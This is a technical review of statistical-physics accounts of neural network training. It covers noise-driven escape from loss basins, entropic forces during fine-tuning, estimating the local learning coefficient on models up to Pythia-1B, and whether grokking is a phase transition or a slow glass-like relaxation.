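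Escape times also change when the noise grows with the loss as the weights climb, according to a calculation by Mori and colleagues, cited by Huang and Deng, for networks trained with squared error. The escape time then depends on the logarithm of the loss at the pass relative to the loss at the bottom, and it follows a power of the learning rate rather than the exponential in Arrhenius's law. If a barrier has an Arrhenius factor of 148, halving the temperature raises that factor to 22,000. Under a power law with an arbitrarily chosen exponent of 5, halving the learning rate would make escape only 32 times slower. Some researchers also report that minibatch noise contains rare, very large kicks, which would let the weights jump out of a basin without climbing gradually, but others dispute the evidence.

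Noise can even push a network towards more sharply curved regions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which solution SGD selects when the network's layers only multiply and add and the labels contain random errors. Among all the perfect solutions, SGD selects the one where minibatch gradients fluctuate least. If the errors are equally large in every output, this is also the flattest solution. If the errors differ in size, the network can have large weights leading to an output whose labels are nearly error-free, because these weights add curvature but little fluctuation.

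Their formula can be applied to a two-layer network with two independent inputs of variance 1 and two outputs that should copy the inputs. If the label errors have variance 1 in one output and 0.0001 in the other, it predicts that SGD ends at a solution with about 18 times the lowest possible curvature. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in several kinds of nonlinear network, including transformers, and the drift towards steeper regions stopped when they switched from minibatches to the full set of examples. The networks in Di Carlo and colleagues' experiments slid towards flatter regions, but the force may not have the same direction on every dataset.

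Some evidence favours the thermal picture. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that each learning rate can be assigned a temperature at which its observed loss and entropy give the lowest free energy among all their runs. This test is limited because they varied only the learning rate, and such temperatures exist whenever loss is an increasing, convex function of entropy. A stricter test would also vary the batch size and check that runs assigned the same temperature have the same loss and entropy.

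*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) proves a stronger result for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are scaled by the same positive factor. Under its assumptions, the long-run distribution of the weights minimises a free energy. If the size of the weights is fixed, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate. If weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, controls their size, the temperature is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would then only halve the temperature. The formulas use a single noise strength, so they don't cover noise that differs between directions.

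### Fine-tuning at a low learning rate

Developers often fine-tune at a much lower learning rate than the original training used. None of the work above on entropic forces tested how this affects a learned behaviour, so what follows is inference.

An entropic barrier measured on the old examples can protect a behaviour only if the new loss happens to have similar walls, or if the developer keeps some old examples in the training data. The same is true of a barrier in the old loss.

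Suppose the walls remain. The entropic force shrinks with the temperature, while the slope of the new loss does not depend on the learning rate. With equal noise in every direction and a barrier of 48T, the new loss can carry the weights over if it falls by more than 48T along the same stretch. That is a drop of more than 0.00048 at T = 0.00001, or more than 0.000048 at a tenth of that temperature. Fine-tuning can therefore easily follow a path that noise would almost never follow, and a lower learning rate weakens the entropic force relative to the slope of the new loss. Changes that fine-tuning drives in a definite direction, such as those that can break refusal in language models, do not need noise.

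The temperature may also fall faster than the learning rate. In experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the temperature of a network that could fit every training example decayed to zero at low learning rates. The entropic force would then vanish as the fit became perfect. They give fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset as a case where a network can fit the data this well.

Barriers in the loss behave in the opposite way. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that smaller steps and larger batches make them harder for noise to cross. So if the old loss still applies, a low learning rate protects a solution better against noise when a ridge surrounds it, but makes it less resistant to a directed push when only steep walls confine it.

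*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment, in which some networks learned a behaviour that developers would want to remove. They were trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added box whose position indicated the class. These networks relied on the small box, and their accuracy collapsed when it appeared in random places. Networks trained without boxes ignored it. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after reordering the neurons. A region of low loss can therefore contain both behaviours, and the point where one changes to the other cannot be identified from the loss along the path.

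Fine-tuning on clean images often left the reliance on the box in place. Lubana and colleagues report that this happened at a small learning rate, while a large one created loss barriers. A small learning rate moves the weights a shorter distance in the same number of steps, which could preserve the old behaviour regardless of entropy. The result may therefore not contradict the idea that a low learning rate makes an old solution easier to leave. Changing only the batch size would separate the effect of temperature from that of distance, because it changes the temperature but not the average step.

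## Language models sampled at chosen temperatures: the local learning coefficient

Entropies calculated from curvature become infinite if even one curvature is zero. Leaving out the flattest directions, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the result depend on the chosen cutoff. The problem is hard to avoid in language models because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with it by measuring volume directly instead of adding up curvatures.

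### Volume in place of curvature

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two weights, in which the loss rises above its minimum by K = (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves K unchanged, so the minima form a line. Counting the directions with nonzero curvature still works here, since one direction is steep and the other is flat. It fails for K = u²v², which is the squared error of a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v when the right output is zero. K is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. The loss rises along the diagonals from the centre of the cross, but every second derivative there is zero, so counting curvatures would treat every direction as flat.

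Volume gives a sensible answer in both cases. Take the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value, and let V(ε) be the volume of that region. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, define the local learning coefficient λ by how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller, logarithmic correction. For (u + v)², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Each further direction in which the loss rises as a square adds ½, so a minimum with d such directions and no others has λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing. For u²v², λ is also ½, but m is 2 because the area around the centre of the cross contributes a logarithmic factor.

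A lower λ means that more volume remains as the tolerance ε shrinks. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the volume falls by a factor of 10 when λ is ½ and by a factor of 10 billion when λ is 5.

This exponent determines how free energy depends on the amount of data. A Bayesian posterior with n examples has temperature 1/n, so most of its probability near a minimum lies where the loss is within roughly λ/n of the lowest value. The volume of that region is proportional to n^(−λ), apart from logarithms, and minus its logarithm is λ ln n. Watanabe's expansion for the free energy, here divided by the temperature, is

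F ≈ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ eventually holds more of the probability. With a million examples, a solution with λ = 1,000 beats one with λ = 1,010 by a factor of n¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰, apart from the bounded terms.

When the losses differ, the more probable solution can change with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has loss 0 and λ = 5, and another has loss 0.01 and λ = 3. The difference in loss favors the first by 0.01n, and the difference in λ favors the second by 2 ln n. These are equal at about 1,460 examples, so the simpler second solution is more probable until then, after which the more accurate first solution is. Some explanations of grokking rely on this kind of reversal.

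However, λ does not depend on how sharply the loss curves. The narrow basin A and the wide basin B each have ten curved directions, so both have λ = 5, even though every curvature in A is 100 times as large as in B. The difference in width changes the bounded term by 23, which is why B remained more probable than A up to about 2,300 examples.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient, λ, for a large language model, so researchers estimate it from how the loss responds to noise. They multiply the average loss by the number of examples n and by an inverse temperature β, so the temperature T of the weights is 1/(nβ). Chen and Murfet credit the usual estimator to Lau and colleagues.

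1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their loss L(w*).
2. Choose nβ and a spring strength γ. The aim is to sample weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).
3. Draw a minibatch, compute the gradient ∇L(w) on it, and add (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η ξ to the weights, where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh list of normal random numbers.
4. Record the loss and go back to step 3. When there are enough samples, average the recorded losses.
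5. Calculate λ̂ = nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)), where ⟨L⟩ is that average.

Entropy-SGD uses the same spring. Without it, the weights could drift along a flat valley and reach a different solution. If the loss term were removed, the spring alone would keep each weight within about 1/√γ of its starting value.

Watanabe's theory suggests β = 1/ln n. For a million examples, this gives an nβ of about 72,000 and a temperature of 0.000014. In practice the sampler often behaves better at other temperatures. For a model with 6.9 billion weights from the open Pythia family, Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 (a temperature of 0.1), with γ = 300 and only 100 steps.

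Multiplying by nβ is the same as dividing by T, so in a quadratic basin the estimator λ̂ equals the heat capacity, N_c/2. The heated classifier with 883 weights had a λ̂ between 10 and 30.

A second estimate of λ is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. It follows from the relation between heat capacity and variance that Jules and colleagues used to check for equilibrium. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), describes estimators of both kinds. On a plot of average loss against temperature, the first estimator is the slope of a straight line from the minimum to the average loss at the chosen temperature, and the second is the slope of the curve at that temperature. They agree if the loss rises in proportion to temperature.

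### Temperature as resolution

Real loss landscapes have directions with very different curvatures, so the estimated local learning coefficient λ depends on the sampling temperature. Let the loss above the minimum be K = u² + 0.0001v², with both weights restricted to between −1 and 1. Both directions are curved, so λ is exactly 1.

At nβ = 100, the temperature is 0.01. Moving v across its whole range changes the loss by at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the temperature, so the samples of v spread almost evenly over that range and the average of v² is about ⅓. The direction u contributes 0.5 to the estimate and v contributes 0.01 × ⅓, for a total of 0.503. At nβ = 10⁷, the loss keeps v within about 0.02 of zero. Both directions then contribute 0.5, and the estimate is 1.

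At intermediate nβ, the two estimators give different values: at nβ = 10,000, the average loss gives 0.75 and the variance gives 0.57. The volume exponent changes in the same way. It is ½ for ε well above 0.0001, where the low-loss region is a strip, and rises to 1 only at smaller ε, where the region becomes an ellipse.

Chen and Murfet apply this idea to patterns in text. They tabulate how often one short sequence of words follows another, and decompose the table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. One strong mode in a large collection of text links openings such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to". Another links several openings to a closing bracket. The simplest modes consist of a single pair of words, and their strength is the square root of the pair's probability.

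They then compare two runs of the sampler that start at the same weights and receive the same random kicks. One uses the real text distribution and the other a version without the weaker modes. Suppose that leaving out these modes changes the gradient by less than A and the loss by less than B wherever the sampler goes. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates of λ then differ by no more than about

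nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

where Q is the largest slope of the loss in the region and M bounds the curvature. With the settings for the 6.9-billion-weight model, and with Q = 10 and M = 20, this is 10A + 20B. Modes that change the gradient and the loss by less than 0.01 could then shift the estimate by at most 0.3. At a higher nβ the same modes could shift it by more, so Chen and Murfet describe temperature as controlling the resolution of the measurement.

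The result requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at these settings. But Chen and Murfet cite a largest curvature of 150 for a small image classifier, and they found no figures for large transformers. The result also puts only an upper bound on the influence of weak patterns, and does not prove that any particular strong pattern affects the estimate.

Still, it may help explain why the estimator works on language models, even though the theory applies to a minimum of the loss and their weights are rarely at one when training stops. The weights may be at a minimum of the part of the loss that comes from patterns the model has already learned, and a hot sampler can measure only that part. Chen and Murfet say this does not completely settle the question.

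Limited resolution can hide behaviours that are rare in the data. In ordinary text, a weight involved in refusing dangerous requests might affect only one example in 10,000, and the term 0.0001v² could represent such a weight. An estimate at nβ = 100 would be almost the same whether v was constrained or free. Measuring the geometry of a rare behaviour would require a much lower temperature or a loss computed on examples where the behaviour occurs.

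### Baselines and minibatch noise

The formula for λ̂ subtracts the loss at w*, so it gives a wrong estimate if w* is not a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, trained five small networks on handwritten digits and applied the estimator throughout training. After the first pass through the data, the average estimate was −3,161, even though the learning coefficient is an exponent for shrinking volume and cannot be negative. The sampler had moved downhill from w*, so the average sampled loss was lower than the loss at w*.

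The variance estimator avoids this problem because adding a constant to the loss leaves the variance unchanged. But each loss is estimated from minibatches, which adds noise, and the formula multiplies the variance of that noise by (nβ)². Cai demonstrates the effect with the loss u², for which λ is ½. At nβ = 10,000, random errors of size 0.002, averaged over 64 evaluations, add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimator gave 6.83.

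Cai's remedy is to evaluate the loss on several minibatches without moving the weights. Any spread among these values must be noise, which can then be measured and subtracted. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size. For u²v² it was 0.43, close to the 0.42 calculated for this temperature and spring. Both values are below λ = ½ because the logarithm in the volume formula makes the estimate approach its limit very slowly.

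In the digit networks, the correction changed the trend in the variance estimate. The uncorrected estimate fell from 3,084 after the first pass to 801 after 40 passes and 559 after 100. At the same points, the corrected estimate fell from 1,385 to 180 and then rose to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value at 40 passes.

Cai calls the result a diagnostic specific to a particular spring width and does not interpret the corrected figure as λ. Even if the loss near w* is a slope with no curvature, the variance estimator gives a positive number, proportional to the square of the slope and to the square of the distance the spring allows. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and spring width, but its average size ranged from 5.5 to 101 across widths, and it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss from the data.

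### Several temperatures at once

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a widely used fine-tuning method that keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it a product of two thin matrices, BA. It is degenerate by construction, because multiplying A by an invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. For a layer with 12 inputs and 12 outputs and an update of rank 2, A and B contain 48 numbers in total, but these can change BA in only 44 independent ways. If the data constrain all 44, λ is 22.

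Ferry and colleagues prove that λ also depends on the frozen network around the adapted layer. Some changes to BA may matter only for inputs that the earlier layers never produce, or their effects may not carry through the later layers to the output. Such changes add less to λ, or nothing.

Ferry and colleagues estimate λ by sampling at 12 inverse temperatures, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1/ln n to 10/ln n. An existing method fits a straight line to the average total loss against 1/β and takes its slope as λ. When the points lie on a curve, that slope depends on which temperatures are included in the fit. Ferry and colleagues instead fit a parabola to the temperatures within a factor of four of 1/β = ln n and use its slope at that point. They run the 12 samplers both independently and with parallel tempering exchanges.

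They tested the estimators on 2,000 artificial examples, for which they knew the correct update to a layer in a small frozen network. When the update and the LoRA matrices both had rank 2, every estimator agreed with a count based on curvature. All the values were below the theoretical maximum, and the gap was larger in deeper layers, as one would expect if the frozen network hid some directions.

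But when the correct update had rank 1 and the matrices allowed rank 8, the estimates were far above the count based on curvature. The spare parts of A and B are close to zero at the solution and affect the output only through their products, as in the u²v² example. The loss has no curvature in these directions, but they still restrict the volume of good solutions. This is direct evidence that sampling can detect structure that curvature misses, though in a problem far smaller than a language model.

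### At a billion weights

Ji and colleagues tested the usual estimator on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints from its training. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first ran the estimator at nβ = 1.77 with a very weak spring, using settings calibrated on small parts of the network at one early checkpoint and adjusted by hand for larger parts. In a sample of cases, the weights ended up a median distance of 4.8 times their typical size from where they started.

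This raised the loss on the closing brackets from 1.38 at the final checkpoint to an average of 10.6 across the sampled models. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 possible tokens would give 10.8. The sampler was no longer near the solution whose surroundings it was supposed to measure.

If the sampled loss is always around 10, λ̂ is roughly nβ(10 − L(w*)), which rises whenever the model's own loss falls, whatever the landscape around w* looks like. This explains why the estimate for the full model had a correlation of 0.99 with minus the loss across the 154 checkpoints. After step 2,000, when the loss was changing less, assuming a constant sampled loss explained only 18% of the variation in one version of the task and 49% in the other. So the estimate depends on more than the model's loss, but a plot of it against training time would mostly show the model getting better.

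The estimates for single components also depended on the size of the weights. The components of Pythia-1B are its 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 larger blocks called MLPs. Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimate with how well they could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal activity. With training time and loss held constant, the median correlation was 0.61. Holding weight size constant as well reduced it to 0.46, and to 0.24 in the version of the task with fewer bracket types.

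Adjusting the sampler did not solve the problem. With the standard settings of the method's software library, the weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. A spring strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, with γ around 700,000, overwhelmed the loss, so the samples reflected little except the spring.

Ji and colleagues therefore changed the measurement. They perturb one component at a time and discard any sample that noticeably changes the model's predictions. In place of the ordinary loss they use the difference between the perturbed and the original predictions, which makes the original weights an exact minimum. In the region that remains, the loss is almost perfectly quadratic, and the estimate is close to

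½ Σ τr²μᵢ/(1 + τr²μᵢ),

where τ is the inverse temperature, r is the typical size of the perturbations relative to the weights, and μᵢ is the curvature in direction i. At τr² = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.495, nearly the full half, and a direction with curvature 0.000001 contributes 0.005.

As the temperature falls, this sum should level off once it includes all the constrained directions. In Pythia-1B it never did, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between steep and flat. The sum grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and faster beyond that. An estimate of λ for such a model is therefore meaningful only when given with its temperature. The part that curvature does not account for was typically 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10,000. Singular learning theory thus added almost nothing to an ordinary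 curvature calculation close to the trained weights, at temperatures where the measurement is reliable. The spare LoRA directions show that this need not hold for every network.

Ji and colleagues removed each of the final checkpoint's 144 components separately and measured how much the model's bracket predictions changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the estimate for that component. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

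### What a low λ means for fine-tuning

A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights preserve a behaviour on one data distribution. Fine-tuning changes that distribution, so a low λ does not guarantee that the behaviour will survive. According to Ji and colleagues, two distributions have the same λ if the target predictions stay the same and no input becomes more common or rarer by more than some fixed factor. Even then, the estimates at a given temperature can differ. Fine-tuning often breaks this condition by leaving out whole categories of input or changing the target predictions. If the target predictions change, the old weights are usually not a minimum of the new loss, and λ is not defined there.

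Suppose an old behaviour has the loss (u + v)², with λ = ½, and training has ended at u = v = 0. Fine-tuning on the loss (u − 1)² then moves u to 1 but leaves v at 0, because the new loss doesn't depend on v. The old loss rises to 1, even though u = 1, v = −1 would make both losses zero. If the old loss had been u² + v², with λ = 1, it would also have risen to 1.

A low λ can mean that there is room for a second skill, but training still has to reach weights that support both skills. The lower λ helps only if the old examples stay in the training mix. With both losses weighted equally, the weights in the first case reach u = 1, v = −1 and the old behaviour is fully preserved. In the second case they stop at u = ½, v = 0, where the old loss is ¼.

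λ also leaves out steepness, which determines how much damage a given displacement does. Estimates at a finite temperature do include some of this information, since steeper directions count for more, so λ̂ might predict forgetting better than λ itself would.

The evidence on which behaviours last through later fine-tuning is indirect. Chen and Murfet, Cai, and Ji and colleagues analyse the landscape around given checkpoints and do not measure this. Ferry and colleagues do study fine-tuning, but their λ describes how complex the update is on the new data. Ji and colleagues come closer by measuring the same weights on artificial brackets and on brackets in natural text. The two rankings of the 144 components correlated at 0.61, so a component that is tightly constrained on one kind of text may be much less constrained on another, even though both involve the same skill.

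A direct test would fine-tune several models with the same loss but different values of λ̂ on the same new data, and measure how much of the old behaviour each one keeps. It would need to control for curvature and weight size, since the results from Pythia-1B suggest that either could produce an apparent effect of λ. Whether the free energy of a pretraining checkpoint predicts how well the model will adapt is a separate question, because a model that learns new things easily may or may not keep the old ones.

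## Grokking: does a memorised solution sit behind a barrier?

A network can find one solution, keep it for thousands of steps, and then replace it with another while training on the same examples. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers learning arithmetic, and called it grokking. In a typical task, the network sees two numbers x and y between 0 and 66 and must give the remainder when x + y is divided by 67. It trains on half of the 4,489 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. The network soon gets every training pair right, but on the test pairs it does little better than guessing, which succeeds 1.5% of the time. Much later, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

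The memorised solution is fragile, since more of the same training removes it, yet it can last about thirty times as long as it took to learn. If a barrier protected it, grokking would be an escape from a metastable state, and the waiting time would depend on temperature. If there were no barrier, the solution's long life would be poor evidence that it is stable.

### A first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares grokking to the condensation of steam. In such a transition, two distinct states become equally favourable, and a system must pass through less probable states to get from one to the other.

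One of their two models has a single hidden layer. Its inputs are lists of d random numbers, and the right answer depends on only one direction in the input space, through a linear term and a smaller cubic one. Rubin and colleagues follow the overlap Φ between that direction and the incoming weights of a hidden neuron. Langevin dynamics with weight decay brings the network to equilibrium, where the probability of each value of Φ is proportional to exp(−d × S(Φ)). In this formula, S is a fixed curve that plays the part of a free energy. Its shape depends on

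u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the strength of the noise (the temperature) and σₐ² a number that sets the typical size of the output weights. At low u, the curve's lowest point is at Φ = 0, so neurons ignore the relevant direction. When u reaches about 30.2, minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep. Halving σ² has the same effect on u as doubling the number of examples. For 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, the formula puts the transition at σ² ≈ 0.18. The cubic term began to appear in the outputs of trained networks at about that noise level, and more abruptly in larger networks.

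The hump between the minima is the free-energy barrier, and its height grows in proportion to d. Past the transition, only some of the neurons switch at first. Each switch reduces the remaining error, so further switches would reduce it by less. Switched and unswitched neurons therefore coexist, like droplets in vapour.

This theory describes equilibrium at different noise levels, data sizes and widths. It does not include training time, so the waiting time has to be inferred from the general argument that barriers slow transitions. The calculation also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the same features form in networks with finite data, where the two errors do differ. But in the theory, the network at Φ = 0 has not learned the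 cubic term, which is different from having memorised the training answers.

### Mapping entropy with Wang–Landau sampling

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier directly. They used a one-layer transformer and three tasks modulo 67: x + y, which is easy to learn; x² + y, which is harder; and x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learns. For each task, they estimated the entropy of all the weights that share a given training loss and test accuracy.

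Ordinary sampling cannot do this. If generalising weights had e¹⁰⁰ times the volume of memorising ones at the same loss, a random walk would reach a memorising network about once in 10⁴³ samples. Wang–Landau sampling avoids this problem by pushing the weights away from places they have already visited. Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, the version for moving particles, works as follows.

1. Divide the plane of log training loss and test accuracy into rectangular bins, and set an entropy estimate S to zero in each.
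2. Treat the weights as the coordinates of moving particles. Accelerate them down the slope of S, towards bins with a lower estimate, and use friction and random kicks to hold the temperature at 1.
3. At every step, raise S a little in and around the current bin. Bins that the weights visit often turn into hills that push them away.
4. Make these additions larger at first, then shrink them in inverse proportion to time, so that the estimate settles.
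5. Stop when the map no longer changes noticeably.

At temperature 1, the probability of a bin is proportional to its volume times exp(−S). The weights visit all bins equally often only if S equals the logarithm of the volume plus a constant, so the final hills give the entropy of each bin up to that constant. In the example above, the entropy estimates for the two kinds of weights would differ by 100.

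The method needs a slope for test accuracy, which normally changes in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each right-or-wrong result with a smooth function of the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. They also confined the weights to a fixed range, because the volume would otherwise be infinite. The map for x + y took 60 million updates and roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

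### A slope where the barrier should be

On this map, an ordinary training run first moves to lower training loss while test accuracy stays low, then to higher test accuracy at low loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy and no increase in loss along the second part of this path, so the free energy L − TS has no barrier there at any temperature. The test accuracy of the most numerous weight settings also changed smoothly with training loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump.

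For both learnable tasks, low-loss weights that generalise occupied far more volume than those that memorise. Typical weights therefore had higher test accuracy than trained weights with the same training loss, a gap that Zhang and colleagues call the high-entropy advantage. A large volume does not guarantee generalisation, though, because on the task that the network could not learn, the most numerous low-loss weights also had poor test accuracy.

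They compare the memorised solution to a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up far from equilibrium, and it then relaxes slowly towards the much larger set of generalising weights. As a check, they rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, at 30. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already shown that this prevents grokking. With the norm fixed, the delay nearly disappeared, and the training run stayed close to the most numerous weights throughout. The high-entropy advantage was also much smaller, so its size depends on which weights one counts.

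Zhang and colleagues then turned the sampler into an optimiser called WanD. It estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone, since an optimiser should not use test data, and has a built-in bias towards low loss. On x + y it generalised after about 2,000 steps, as fast as AdamW (the Adam optimiser with weight decay), but test accuracy rose with almost no delay after training accuracy. The norm of the network's weights grew to about 175. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had explained grokking by a slow drift of the norm into a favourable range, but the networks trained with WanD generalised far outside that range. The norm may still matter to the delay under AdamW, since fixing it at 30 nearly removed that delay.

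On x² + y, WanD was nearly three times as fast as AdamW, but the comparison is not fair because it mixed the two optimisers in proportions that depended on the test accuracy.

### Barriers that the map could miss

The two accounts conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Rubin and colleagues studied two-layer networks with squared error, at temperatures set by added noise, whereas the transformers had a cross-entropy loss and the entropy map has no single temperature. Test accuracy also depends on many neurons together. If neurons switched one at a time, each over a small barrier, a single neuron's overlap could have separate minima while test accuracy rose smoothly.

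A map in two coordinates can also hide a barrier, because each bin adds up the volume of all weights with the same loss and accuracy, wherever they are in weight space. Suppose that memorising and generalising weights form two regions separated by a ridge. The memorising region has a log volume of 100 at zero test accuracy and 90 at 50%, where it ends. The generalising region has 80 at zero, 110 at 50% and 150 at 100%. The map shows only the combined log volumes, about 100, 110 and 150. These rise with accuracy, although a network in the memorising region would have less volume available as its accuracy improved and would then meet the ridge. The sampler could still visit both regions by going around the ridge through weights with a high loss. Similarly, the average energy of the p-spin model shows nothing unusual at the temperature where the model becomes trapped.

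Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, built a small network whose loss landscape certainly has a barrier. The network has 170 weights in three linear layers, and its task contains two features. A penalty on large weights creates a local minimum in which the network ignores a feature, because the feature has little effect on the output until the weights in all three layers grow together. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Networks started in the minimum where only one feature is learned stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly.

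When they varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991), as Arrhenius's law predicts. The slope gave a barrier of 0.15, but they calculate a barrier of only 0.003 along the lowest path out. They attribute the difference to entropy and curvature in the other directions. But a purely entropic barrier wouldn't change the slope, because the height of such a barrier is proportional to temperature. The slope also depends on the constant that converts learning rate divided by batch size into a temperature, and an error in that constant could account for much of the fiftyfold gap.

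This experiment shows that a barrier can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the trap had to be set deliberately and a network of this kind cannot memorise. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 passes, but then both fell together, whereas in grokking the training accuracy is already perfect when the test accuracy starts to rise.

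The AdamW runs of Zhang and colleagues give a more direct argument against a barrier. They used all the training examples at every step, so there was no minibatch noise. The networks still generalised, so leaving the memorised solution did not require noise. Momentum can carry an optimiser over a small bump, but otherwise the path must have led downhill on the combination of training loss and weight decay. Without noise, an entropic barrier could not have held the networks back either.

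The comparison with glass is also limited because these networks trained without noise. A glass relaxes because heat keeps its molecules moving, whereas small gradients and weight decay moved the networks' weights. The entropy map shows where noisy training would probably end up, but it does not explain what moved the weights in these runs.

### Is there a phase transition at all?

Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite size, so a sharp rise in one training run is not enough to establish one. Physicists therefore check whether a change becomes sharper in larger systems and whether it settles at a definite point. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to addition modulo a prime p, with p as the system size. They trained a two-layer transformer from 50 random starts, for up to 40,000 steps each, at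 every combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions (the share of all pairs used for training).

Their order parameter comes from the network's internal activity on held-out pairs. It is the logarithm of the variance in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others, and it rises when the activity organises itself around a few patterns. From its spread over the 50 starts they calculated

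U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over starts. Near a true transition, curves of U against the training fraction should cross at the same fraction for every size. They crossed near 0.39. In a finer set of runs, with six primes up to 397, they crossed near 0.42, and the spread of the crossing points shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

The variance between starts also peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p. Bi and colleagues compared a power law with a curve that levels off, as it would in a gradual change. The power law fitted better by 16.8 on the Akaike scale, a standard measure for comparing models. With six sizes, this means its squared error was about 16 times smaller. The result clearly favours the power law, but the comparison used only those six sizes and one alternative curve.

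The data are inconclusive about whether the transition is first-order. U became negative at the two largest primes, which suggests that it is. But the distribution of the order parameter across the 50 starts had only one peak, and a first-order transition should produce two, one for each coexisting state.

These tests concern a transition that occurs as the amount of data changes, so they fit the theory of Rubin and colleagues better than they fit a simple slowdown. Slow relaxation could still contribute, because a run that has not generalised after 40,000 steps counts as disordered even if it would have generalised later. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, show how much a time limit can matter. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 for up to 40,000 passes. At a training fraction of 0.40, all 16 networks generalised, after 9,899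 passes on average. At 0.30, 11 of 16 generalised, after 28,861 to 37,838 passes, and at 0.25 none did. Each fraction had its own random choice of training pairs, which may also have affected the results. Repeating the finite-size test with a limit several times longer would show whether the crossing point moves.

### How the weights move while they wait

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights during the plateau in 20 runs on x² + y modulo 67. They again used all the training examples at every step. With AdamW, the networks memorised within about 100 passes and generalised at about 3,000.

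The distance the weights moved in 20 passes fell from about 1 to 0.01 as the network memorised, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. Chan and colleagues also copied the network at different points in training, added very weak noise to each copy, and measured how similar the copies remained. Copies made at the start drifted apart, stayed about equally similar during the plateau, and drifted further apart after the network had generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes remained almost identical for much longer. The team interprets this dependence on age as the ageing seen in spin glasses.

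Their third measurement compares the length of the path with the distance between its ends. The value is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk, and it fell to about 1 once the network had memorised the training data. This fits a slow slide along a channel better than confinement in a trap. Weights held behind a barrier would jitter in place until a rare escape, but these weights and their copies kept moving in nearly the same direction.

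Chan and colleagues then disturbed the motion by swapping random pairs of weights within a layer, about 1% of them at a time, whenever that layer's path became nearly straight. They undid a swap only if the loss rose above its value at the start of training. Networks trained this way generalised at about 650 passes. Large random changes to all the weights also shortened the delay, so swapping is not essential.

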